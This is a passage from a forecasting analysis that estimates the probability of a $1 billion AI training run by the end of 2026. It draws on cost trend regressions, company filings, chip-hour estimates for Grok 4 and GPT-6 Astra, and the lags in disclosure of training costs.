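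- **Growth rate, 0.10 a year.** The regression's own interval implies about 0.055. The published rates disagree by more than that, so a wider value seems safer.
- **Timing, one year.** The gaps between records in the table range from 4 to 36 months, with a standard deviation of about 11 months.

Over a short period, the starting level and the timing matter most. The growth rate contributes a spread of only 0.15 eighteen months ahead, but 0.4 four years ahead, which is more than either the starting level or the timing contributes if the growth rate is 2.4.

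### Why the record differs from the trend line

The regression line describes the typical frontier model, which costs much less than the most expensive one. If the 41 models were spread evenly over the period, an R-squared of 0.58 would imply a standard deviation around the line of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The sample contains about five models a year, and the highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The most expensive model of a year should therefore cost about six times as much as the typical one. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, the typical model would take about two years to reach that cost. The true gap is probably smaller, because some of the scatter comes from errors in the cost estimates.

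Cottier and colleagues avoid this problem by extrapolating from GPT-4, which was the record, and taking only the slope from the regression. This works as long as the record stays about the same distance above the regression line. The gap would widen if more developers trained models near the frontier, because the expected maximum rises with the number of draws. The highest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and going from five models a year to ten would raise the expected record by a factor of 1.8 even if the typical cost did not change. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts models that use more than a tenth as much computation as the largest run. It projects 11 such models in 2030 in its median scenario, and 3 and 56 in the other two.

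The chance that at least one developer crosses the threshold depends on how closely the developers' decisions are linked. If five developers each have a 20% chance and decide independently, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they either all cross or all don't, it is 20%. Real developers fall somewhere in between, because they buy chips from the same few suppliers and raise money from many of the same investors.

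On the other hand, the record in a table of uncertain estimates tends to be biased upward, because a model is more likely to top the table if its cost was overestimated. Grok 4's $500 million may well be too high for this reason, although the table doesn't show by how much.

### $1 billion by the end of 2026

The formula can give a probability that some run actually costs more than $1 billion by 31 December 2026, but the result depends on which record one starts from.

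GPT-4 cost $40 million and came out 3.8 years before the deadline. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the projected cost at the deadline is $40 million × 2.4^3.8, or about $1.1 billion. That is 0.05 orders of magnitude above the threshold. With a total spread *s* of 0.64, the probability of exceeding the threshold is Φ(0.07), or 53%.

Grok 4 cost $500 million and came out 1.48 years before the deadline. At the same growth rate, the projected cost crosses the threshold in late April 2026 and reaches about $1.8 billion by the deadline. That is 0.26 orders of magnitude above the threshold, and *s* is 0.53, so the probability is Φ(0.49), or 69%.

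The two answers differ because Grok 4 cost about 1.6 times what the trend from GPT-4 implies for July 2025. Starting from Grok 4 means assuming that this excess will last, rather than disappear as the forecast from GPT-4 assumes. The later starting point uses more information and gives any error in the growth rate less time to compound.

The next table shows how the probability from Grok 4 changes with the assumed spreads. Each row changes only the values that it names.

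| Assumed spreads | Total spread *s* | Probability from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0.34, growth 0.10, timing 1 year | 0.53 | 69% |
| Level 0.15 | 0.43 | 73% |
| Level 0.50 | 0.65 | 66% |
| Growth 0.055 | 0.52 | 69% |
| Growth 0.20 | 0.59 | 67% |
| Timing 6 months | 0.42 | 73% |
| Timing 18 months | 0.68 | 65% |
| All three at the lower value | 0.26 | 85% |
| All three at the higher value | 0.81 | 63% |

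From GPT-4 the probability stays between 52% and 56% for all the same changes. The projection from there lies almost on the threshold, and widening a bell curve that is centred on the threshold leaves half of it on each side. It would be a mistake to read this stability as confidence, since a small change in the growth rate moves the whole curve:

| Growth a year | Projection from GPT-4 | Probability | Projection from Grok 4 | Probability |
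|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | $240 million | 13% | $1.0 billion | 50% |
| 2.0× | $560 million | 33% | $1.4 billion | 62% |
| 2.4× | $1.1 billion | 53% | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| 3.0× | $2.6 billion | 72% | $2.5 billion | 75% |
| 3.5× | $4.7 billion | 81% | $3.2 billion | 78% |

Even with no further growth, the probability extrapolated from Grok 4 would stay above zero, because Grok 4 itself may have cost more than $1 billion. With a spread of 0.34 on its estimated cost, the chance of that is about one in five. At cloud prices, which are typically about double, its cost would already be roughly $1 billion.

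The 69% has another flaw, which none of the spreads corrects. The formula treats the record as equally likely to be above or below the projected line, but a line that starts from a new record is usually above the later record, which stays flat until the next jump. For example, a straight line on the logarithmic scale from GNMT to Grok 4 was at $49 million just before the release of GPT-3.5, when the actual record was $4 million. Over the whole period, the record averaged about a third of the line's value. If the same shortfall applied at the end of 2026, the projection would be about $600 million instead of $1.8 billion, and the probability would drop to 34%.

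The probability should go back up for two reasons. Because the table is missing some models, the true record was higher than the table shows for at least some of the period, so the true shortfall was smaller. The table also uses publication dates, but a run only has to finish to count as a crossing. When the end date of a run is unknown, Cottier and colleagues assume that the developer published the model 60 days later. Allowing for 60 days raises the original 69% to 73%, and allowing for the seven months that OpenAI took with GPT-4 raises it to 82%.

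Where a forecast falls between 34% and 82% depends on how much the forecaster trusts the table. Someone who thinks it contains nearly every large run should stay near 34%. The table's known gaps are a good reason to go higher, and a probability a little above 50% seems defensible for a forecast made in July 2025.

A forecaster working late in 2026 also knows that no $1 billion run has appeared in the table. How much this matters depends on how often such a run would have received an estimate by then. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them would. Starting from 69%, Bayes' rule gives

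$$\frac{0.69 \times 0.5}{0.69 \times 0.5 + 0.31} \approx 0.53$$

The empty table would rule out a crossing to date if estimates were certain to appear, but it would leave the probability at 69% if they never appeared.

### Reasons for slower growth

All of these calculations assume a constant growth rate. OpenAI's GPT models are the clearest evidence against that assumption. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered model used roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the previous one. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model just before it.

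Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found it cheaper to scale post-training than pre-training, the stage before it. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning in post-training much more effective. In Epoch's example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched in performance, roughly, with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, but even a much smaller saving would give a developer a reason to delay its next record run.

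The saving affected the whole industry. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training computation. The largest runs grew much faster, but they did not always produce the best models, which weakens the case for paying for them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's computation and did not clearly beat its rivals.

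Final runs also compete for chips with other research and with serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research computing budget on the final runs of released models, so a company's total spending can rise quickly while its largest run stays the same size. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's cost of running its models quadrupled in 2025 and that the company had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice.

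Chip supply is also growing more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew by about 6 times a year in 2023 but has grown by only 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs keep growing by 5 times a year, their share of the new computing power will double every year. Because the share starts small, this can continue for some time, but not indefinitely. Once the share stops growing, the computation in the largest run will grow by 2.5 times a year and its cost by 2.5/1.49, or about 1.7 times. For a forecaster who expects this to happen soon, the relevant growth rates are near the top row of the growth table.

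Training costs have grown partly because runs have become longer, but runs will not keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI assumes the largest runs now last 100 days and expects a maximum of about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for newer chips.

Lenders could become more cautious too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that most of the debt financing the chips for Anthropic's new data centers depends on a promise from Broadcom, which supplies them, to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Investors who lent with that promise accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion. Those who lent without it, and who would also be repaid after the others, demanded 8.5%. A developer whose suppliers would not take on such risks would have to pay higher interest or build less.

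None of this is likely to stop a $1 billion run by itself. A 100-day run on new chips uses up about 9% of their value, so a $1 billion run takes a cluster worth about $11 billion. In May 2025 Epoch AI reported that clusters of roughly that size were already under construction, and they are used even in its conservative scenario, in which disappointing progress discourages developers from larger runs. Power is unlikely to prevent a run of this size either. In Epoch AI's figures, a data center with 1.1 gigawatts of capacity cost about $35 billion, which suggests that an $11 billion cluster would need roughly a third of a gigawatt. Power matters more for higher thresholds. When Epoch checked its scenarios for 2030 against the likely electricity supply, it halved the cost of the largest cluster in the aggressive scenario, to $1 trillion, and lowered the median scenario's figure by about a third,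 to $200 billion.

Training pauses delay spending, and the formula can account for them with a shorter *T*. If every leading developer paused for two weeks, the projected cost would fall by 3%. A six-month pause would reduce the 69% probability to 55%. A pause at one company has less effect because a rival can still set the record, unless the paused company was about to set it. A developer that keeps buying chips during a pause may also do a larger run afterward than it had planned.

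### Reasons for faster growth

Growth has been faster than 2.4 times a year for most of the period that matters to a forecaster now. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, costs grew by 3.0 times a year, the same rate as in the regression without Google's chips. Epoch AI put the growth in spending on the largest cluster at about 3 times a year and expected runs to lengthen by about 13% a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 on Epoch's dashboard. These estimates are not independent, because they draw on much of the same data. But the 2.4 rate depends a good deal on models from before 2020, and there is no strong reason to think that the costs of game-playing programs in the 2010s help much in predicting those of language models in 2026.

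The shift to reinforcement learning may have been a one-time saving. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training would match it after eight months. Tripling post-training would then add far more to the cost of the whole run than it did at the start. Epoch therefore did not expect the pace to last much more than a year, and thought the model after GPT-5 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. It noted that this might not happen, for example if good training data or practice tasks for reinforcement learning ran short.

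If developers go back to larger runs, they will have the computers for them, because they kept building data centers while the growth of training runs slowed. Cottier and colleagues had projected that the most power-hungry training run would draw 1 gigawatt in 2028. By November 2026, Epoch AI described the largest data centers as already approaching that capacity. A data center need not devote all its power to one run, but a developer that did could reach 1 gigawatt well before the projected date.

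Final runs take a small share of research computing, which also leaves room for their cost to grow. A company that spends 10% of its budget on final runs can double their cost by moving another 10% of the budget out of experiments, without raising any money. Budgets are also rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending on computing at a factor of 4 a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. If final runs kept their share and the developers did not spread the money over more models, the record cost would grow at about those rates, which are in the bottom rows of the growth table or slightly beyond them.

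Investors have so far been willing to pay. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. Much of that money was in place before revenue rose sharply in 2026, so the lenders were betting on future growth. Some lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, compared with just over 1 gigawatt in the first deal.

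The regression cannot capture the effect of competition. In Epoch's account, OpenAI kept GPT-5 small partly because rivals were ahead of it in coding and it had no time for a longer run. The same pressure could favour a very large run once a developer shows that larger runs are worthwhile again. Only one developer has to believe this for a new record to be set, and after Grok 4 the record only has to double to reach $1 billion. Four of the six steps in Epoch's table were larger than a doubling.

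## What company accounts and computing clusters reveal

The growth rates given so far come largely from one table of estimates, which has shown no new record cost since Grok 4. Two other kinds of evidence can be used to check whether costs have kept rising. A company's total computing bill sets an upper limit on what it spent on any single run. A rough count of the chips a developer used gives an estimate that does not depend on the company's accounts.

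### Anthropic's computing bill

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

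Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates by subtraction how much of Anthropic's compute spending went to developing models. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A $1 billion run would take about 17% of that, so Anthropic could have afforded one.

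Anthropic's accounts do not show that any single training run cost more than the sum in question, because the company does not separate training from research or give a cost for any model. Spending on training and research could also be less than $5.93 billion, because Anthropic's own use of Claude may account for a large part of that figure. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

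Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted a week after the first filing, added figures for the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the computing bill for the first nine months as $18.808 billion, which puts the third quarter at $9.86 billion. That was 382% more than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) gives the second quarter's bill as $5.6 billion, so the first quarter's must have been about $3.3 billion, and the bill roughly tripled in half a year. Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* compares an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and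 puts the growth at a factor of 4 per year.

Some of the latest increase in computing costs comes from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not say how much more. If the short-term price were double the long-term price, the quarter's computing would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices.

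The two prices also make it harder to say what one run costs. Anthropic treats all its chips as a single pool, so nothing ties a run to a particular contract. A forecaster could use the pool's average price, or use the higher short-term price, arguing that the run forced the company to rent extra capacity at short notice. If short-term capacity costs even 30% more, a run that costs $800 million at long-term prices would cost more than $1 billion at short-term ones.

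Either way, the figure would be closer to the cloud-price measure than to amortized cost, because Anthropic rents most of its chips. At the average ratio of two to one between these measures, a run would have to cost Anthropic $2 billion to cross $1 billion in amortized cost. That would be 34% of the half-year sum instead of 17%.

The filing can also be used to check older figures that came from leaks. Epoch AI had used reports in The Information, a technology news site, to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, of which $4.1 billion was for research and training and $2.7 billion was for serving customers. The company has since reported $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, and the 382% increase implies about $2.05 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter's bill was between those for the third quarter and the first quarter of 2026, the year's total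 was between $6.4 billion and $7.7 billion. The leaked figures were about right, which is some reason to trust similar reports about OpenAI.

Anthropic's signed contracts give some idea of the next year. By the time of the amendment, its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. On the same assumption about late 2025, the bill for the previous twelve months was $21 billion to $22 billion, so the signed contracts alone would more than triple it. The comparison is rough, because a payment that falls due in one year may be for computing in another. Anthropic can also leave some contracts early. Its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Still, Anthropic has now largely contracted for one more year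 of growth at roughly the recent rate, so a forecaster need not rely on extrapolation alone.

### How much of the bill goes to one run

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 is the best available guide to how a developer divides its computing spending. It puts the total at around $5 billion, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on scaling experiments, generating synthetic data, and basic research.

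Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports but had to estimate the final runs itself. It priced them at cloud rates, since OpenAI owned few chips in 2024. For one run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three highest gives $1.2 billion. But the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the cost has a 90% interval of about $200 million to $750 million, with a central value of about $390 million.

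The 10% is uncertain for reasons beyond those ranges. The spending is for calendar year 2024, while the released models span the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The spending total is also in doubt. According to Epoch AI, press reports listed $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and it was not entirely clear what the labels meant. Together the two items come to $4 billion, which would raise the share to 12.5%.

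The $500 million covers only models that OpenAI released, which is a more awkward problem for threshold questions. The cost of a large run that produced a disappointing model, or a model the company chose not to release, would be in the other 90%.

The cost of the largest released run can be written as a product:

$$C_{\text{largest}} = B \cdot r \cdot f \cdot q$$

Here *B* is the company's computing bill, *r* is the share of the bill that goes to research and training, *f* is the share of research and training spending that goes to final runs, and *q* is the largest model's share of spending on final runs. Company accounts give *B* and some idea of *r*, but contain almost no information about *f* and *q*.

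For Anthropic, *B* was $18.8 billion from January to September 2026. If *r* stayed at 66%, its estimated minimum for the first half (including internal use), then *r* × *B* was $12.5 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about triple the $16 billion that news media reported for 2025. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 are broadly consistent with the $16 billion figure, since close to half of the company's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. How OpenAI will divide the $50 billion is unknown, so the table assumes that half goes to research and training.

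| Share of research computing spent on final runs (*f*) | Anthropic, all final runs, January–September 2026 | Share one model needs to reach $1 billion | OpenAI, all final runs, 2026 | Share one model needs to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.6 billion | impossible | $1.25 billion | 80% |
| 10% | $1.25 billion | 80% | $2.5 billion | 40% |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | 40% | $5 billion | 20% |
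| 30% | $3.7 billion | 27% | $7.5 billion | 13% |

On this evidence, a $1 billion run at Anthropic looks less likely than the 17% estimated earlier. If the company divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, a single model would have needed four-fifths of its spending on final runs to reach $1 billion, and Anthropic released several models in that time, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in September. Under the same assumption, a model at OpenAI would need only two-fifths of the company's spending on final runs.

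Nobody outside these companies knows whether the 10% share still holds. Epoch AI later looked beyond OpenAI and again found that final runs took a minority of research computing, but that could mean 10% or 40%. Even a rich company has reasons to keep the share low. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so the chips it uses for training could have earned money serving them. In the first half of 2026, the company took in about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Extra customers might bring in less than the average, but even at half that rate, a $1 billion run would mean forgoing more than $3 billion in sales.

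### What accounts can rule out

Accounts are much better at showing that a company did not cross a threshold than that it did. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published enough detail in their listing documents for Epoch AI to separate their research computing from the rest.

| Company and period | Research computing | All expenses | Cost of a $1 billion run relative to research computing |
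|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $314 million | 7 times |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $312 million | 5.5 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | $4.1 billion | $9.7 billion | 0.24 times |

Neither Chinese company could have done a $1 billion run in these periods, whatever one assumes about *f* and *q*. Even a $100 million run would have taken 70% of MiniMax's research computing and 55% of Z.ai's. Ruling out runs this way works best for companies that rent their chips. A company that buys chips records only their annual depreciation as an expense, so its expenses can look small relative to its cluster. The method also fails if a partner supplies computing for free.

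Accounts therefore shorten the list of companies worth watching for a threshold question. At $1 billion, the list is probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the five developers that Epoch considers to have the most computing power. Google's and Meta's accounts are less useful than Anthropic's because both companies also use AI chips for tasks such as choosing which advertisements to show, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies.

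xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose own filing gives a different kind of evidence, the price of a large block of computing. Anthropic agreed to pay nearly $1.25 billion a month to rent it, according to Techopedia. The agreement covers all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, which Epoch AI rates as equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. If one ignores Colossus 2, $15 billion a year works out at $5.70 per H100-hour. That is an upper limit. If the part of Colossus 2 doubles the capacity, the price is about $2.85. Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, and notes that prices for chip-hours rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026.

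### Counting chips: Grok 4

The second check starts from the hardware, and Grok 4 is the obvious case because it holds the record for cost. Epoch AI estimates that the training run cost $490 million, which its table rounds to about $500 million, and used 246 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 102 days to supply those hours, and one of 200,000 would take 51.

Epoch estimated the number of chip-hours without a figure from xAI. It started from what was known about the training of Grok-3, the previous model, and assumed how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4. It also assumed which version of the H100 was in Colossus. The cost estimate for the most expensive run on record therefore depends on a guess about how Grok 4's training compared with Grok-3's. The guess may be good, but if the scale-up was twice as large as Epoch assumed, Grok 4 cost close to $1 billion.

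Dividing Grok 4's $490 million cost by its 246 million chip-hours gives about $2 per chip-hour. That is within the range of $1.50 to $3 that Epoch used for OpenAI's rented chips, so the usual rule that cloud prices are double may not apply here. Epoch estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5% of the total. The run would cost more than $1 billion only if the price per chip-hour were above $4.07. At the prices implied by Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the same chip-hours would cost between $700 million and $1.4 billion, but those are 2026 prices for a customer that needed chips quickly.

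Epoch's other figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of arithmetic, provides a check on the chip-hours. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so to do that much arithmetic in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their top speed. Utilization is typically 30% to 50%, which would mean 280 million to 470 million chip-hours and a cost of $560 million to $930 million at the same price. The mismatch could be explained if xAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. Measured against that higher speed, utilization would be 29%. Both of Epoch's figures are rough and rest on much the same evidence, so this check tests only whether they are consistent with each other. It suggests that if $490 million is wrong, it is slightly more likely to be too low than too high, although the upward bias expected in any record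 is a reason to think the opposite.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is a natural candidate for the first $1 billion run. One press estimate puts its cost at about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. The calculation has three inputs:

- **More than 100,000 GPUs.** This comes from a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. He is in a good position to know, since his company makes the chips, though he also has an interest in large numbers.
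- **90 to 120 days.** This is an assumption. It is in line with the 100 days that Epoch assumes for the largest runs, but that figure is an assumption too.
- **$2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.** This is also an assumption, about what OpenAI pays under private contracts.

With exactly 100,000 chips, the low values for time and price give $540 million and the high values give $1.01 billion. This range reflects only uncertainty about time and price, because the estimate treats "more than 100,000" chips as 100,000. The next table shows the estimated cost if the real number was larger, using two larger clusters as illustrations.

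| Chips | 90 days at $2.50 | 105 days at $3 | 120 days at $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $540 million | $760 million | $1.01 billion |
| 150,000 | $810 million | $1.13 billion | $1.51 billion |
| 200,000 | $1.08 billion | $1.51 billion | $2.02 billion |

At the middle values for time and price, a run on about 132,000 chips would cost $1 billion. Assuming that the ranges for time and price are 90% intervals with independent errors, the chance that the run cost more than $1 billion is about 1% if OpenAI used exactly 100,000 chips. The chance rises to 57% if the number of chips has a 90% interval of 100,000 to 200,000. The probability therefore depends almost entirely on how one reads "more than" in Huang's remark, which he probably did not intend for use in cost estimates.

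The cost also depends on which chips he was counting. A price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour is reasonable for an H100, but Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation, already made up most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025. A Blackwell chip does more work per hour and costs more to rent. At $4 an hour, 100,000 chips running for 105 days would cost $1 billion. But the chips may not all have worked on the final run from beginning to end. Some may have run experiments, or joined only for reinforcement learning, which would lower the cost.

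These figures are all based on cloud prices. At 100,000 chips for 105 days, GPT-6 Astra used 252 million chip-hours, almost the same as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. At Grok 4's price of $2 an hour, Astra would have cost about $500 million, close to Grok 4's $490 million. A forecaster who concludes from Astra's $1 billion figure that the record has doubled may only be seeing a higher price per chip-hour.

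OpenAI's total bill does little to narrow the estimate of GPT-6 Astra's cost. A cost of $540 million to $1.01 billion would be 1% to 2% of the $50 billion bill for 2026. Assuming half the bill goes to research and training, and a tenth of that to final runs, it would be 22% to 40% of spending on final runs. Both ends of that range are plausible for a company's flagship model, and so is a cost of $1.5 billion, at 60%. GPT-4.5 may well have taken more than 60% in its year, since it was the biggest model in a total of only $500 million. The bill is therefore consistent with a cost above $1 billion, and the chip count comes very close to implying one, but neither is precise enough to show which side of $1 billion the model falls on. A reliable figure for the number and type of chips would narrow the estimate more than another year of accounts would.

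## Disclosure lags, secrecy and selective publication

Better evidence about a training run often becomes public, but it can come too late to be used for the forecasting question. GPT-4 is the example with the best-documented dates.

### GPT-4's dates

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released the model on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). During those seven months, the public did not know that training had ended. A commenter on the Manifold market *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* cited this gap as a reason why such questions would be hard to settle.

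GPT-4's release did not settle what it had cost to train, because OpenAI's report omitted the price, the hardware and the amount of computation. The report's charts of performance against computation set GPT-4's computation to 1, so readers could learn that GPT-4 took up to 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's small test models, but not the actual amount for either.

At an MIT event in mid-April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman about the reported $100 million cost of training GPT-4. He said the cost was more than that but didn't say what it included, and Fortune (2024) called his answer vague. OpenAI had not confirmed the figure before then, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. A few days after the event, Fortune (2023) was still describing $100 million as the "reported" cost.

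The first systematic outside estimates came a year later. Stanford HAI published its cloud-price figure of $78 million in April 2024, and Cottier and colleagues followed in May with $40 million in amortized cost. Altman's remark came 8 months after training ended, the cloud-price figure 20 months after, and the amortized figure 21 months after.

Suppose a question had asked whether any model trained by the end of 2022 had cost $100 million. Nobody outside OpenAI could have answered it at the deadline. Four months later, a resolver could have resolved it Yes by citing Altman, if the question counted development cost. If it specified amortized cost, the resolver would have had to wait until 17 months after the deadline for the first usable figure, which pointed to No.

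### Lags for other models

The next table gives the same dates for nine more models. The end of training is known, at least roughly, only for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the others, the last column adds the 60 days that Cottier and colleagues assume between the end of a run and publication. "Outsider" means anyone but the developer, such as Lambda, a cloud company that estimated GPT-3's cost when the model came out.

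| Model | Released | First widely known cost figure | Source | Months from release | Months from end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $4.6 million, mid-2020 | Outsider | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Over $100 million, April 2023 | Developer | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $191 million, April 2024 | Outsider | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | A few tens of millions, January 2025 | Developer | 7 | 9 to 12 |
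| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.6 million, December 2024 | Developer | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $0.3 million on top of V3, September 2025 | Developer | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A few tens of millions, February 2025 | Developer | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Slightly less than Grok 4, September 2025 | Outsider | 7 | 9 |
| Palmyra X5 (Writer) | By May 2025 | $7–8 million, December 2025 | Developer | 7 or more | 9 or more |
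| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million, September 2025 | Outsider | 2 | 4 |

Among models in Epoch AI's cost table, the median lag from the end of training to a published cost figure is seven months. This is too short as a guide to future runs, because the table includes a model only once somebody has published its cost. Grok-3 came out in February 2025 and still had no entry 21 months later. Adding it raises the median to eight months, and other models are missing too.

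Some of the delay comes from publication schedules rather than secrecy. The AI Index comes out once a year, so for a model released on a random date, the next edition is six months away on average. A developer can shorten the delay by publishing the chip-hours used in training, even if it doesn't disclose the cost. Meta did this when it released Llama 3.1, so anyone could estimate the cost that day by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price.

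### Thinning coverage

A copy of Epoch AI's cost table dated 2 December 2026 lists 59 models. Thirteen were released in 2021, seven in 2023 and seven between January and mid-August 2024. The table includes only one model released in the more than 27 months since then, Grok 4, and none from 2026. Its latest OpenAI model is GPT-4, its latest Google model is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and it has no Anthropic models.

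The table is missing at least one existing estimate, Epoch's rough cost for GPT-4.5, so it may be thin partly because it hasn't been kept up to date. A question that relied on the table alone would miss that figure.

The inputs to cost estimates are often missing. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023 but had training compute figures for only 44. Epoch also notes that its data lag behind training runs and will never include models that nobody announces.

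Lags can bias growth rates too. The yearly number of notable models with a known amount of computation has fallen slightly since 2021. For its aggressive scenario, Epoch attributed the entire decline to late reporting, which raised the assumed growth in the number of models from 18% to 25% a year.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern computing: the amount used in the final run, the total including research, the length of the run, the hardware, who provided it, how the company divides computing among teams, energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

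| Developer | Computing indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

The average score is 26%. Nine companies named their computing provider and only nine scored above zero, so Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI must each have earned their single point for doing so. Google's disclosure reveals little, since it trains on its own chips. None of the five companies with a realistic chance of a $1 billion run met more than two of the nine indicators. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computation for the models believed to have used the most. Forecasters therefore have the least information for questions about high thresholds.

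Only IBM and Writer stated what their models had cost. IBM said an 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for computing. The ratio of total cost to final run is 5 for IBM and about 1.25 for Writer, a wider spread than Cottier and colleagues allowed for, though IBM's total includes $4 million for processing data. Both models cost 1% of $1 billion or less.

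The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition had 55 new indicators and stricter standards for several others, though Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents the fall as a marked drop in openness. Participation is a cleaner measure. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before, such as AI21 Labs, which reported its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

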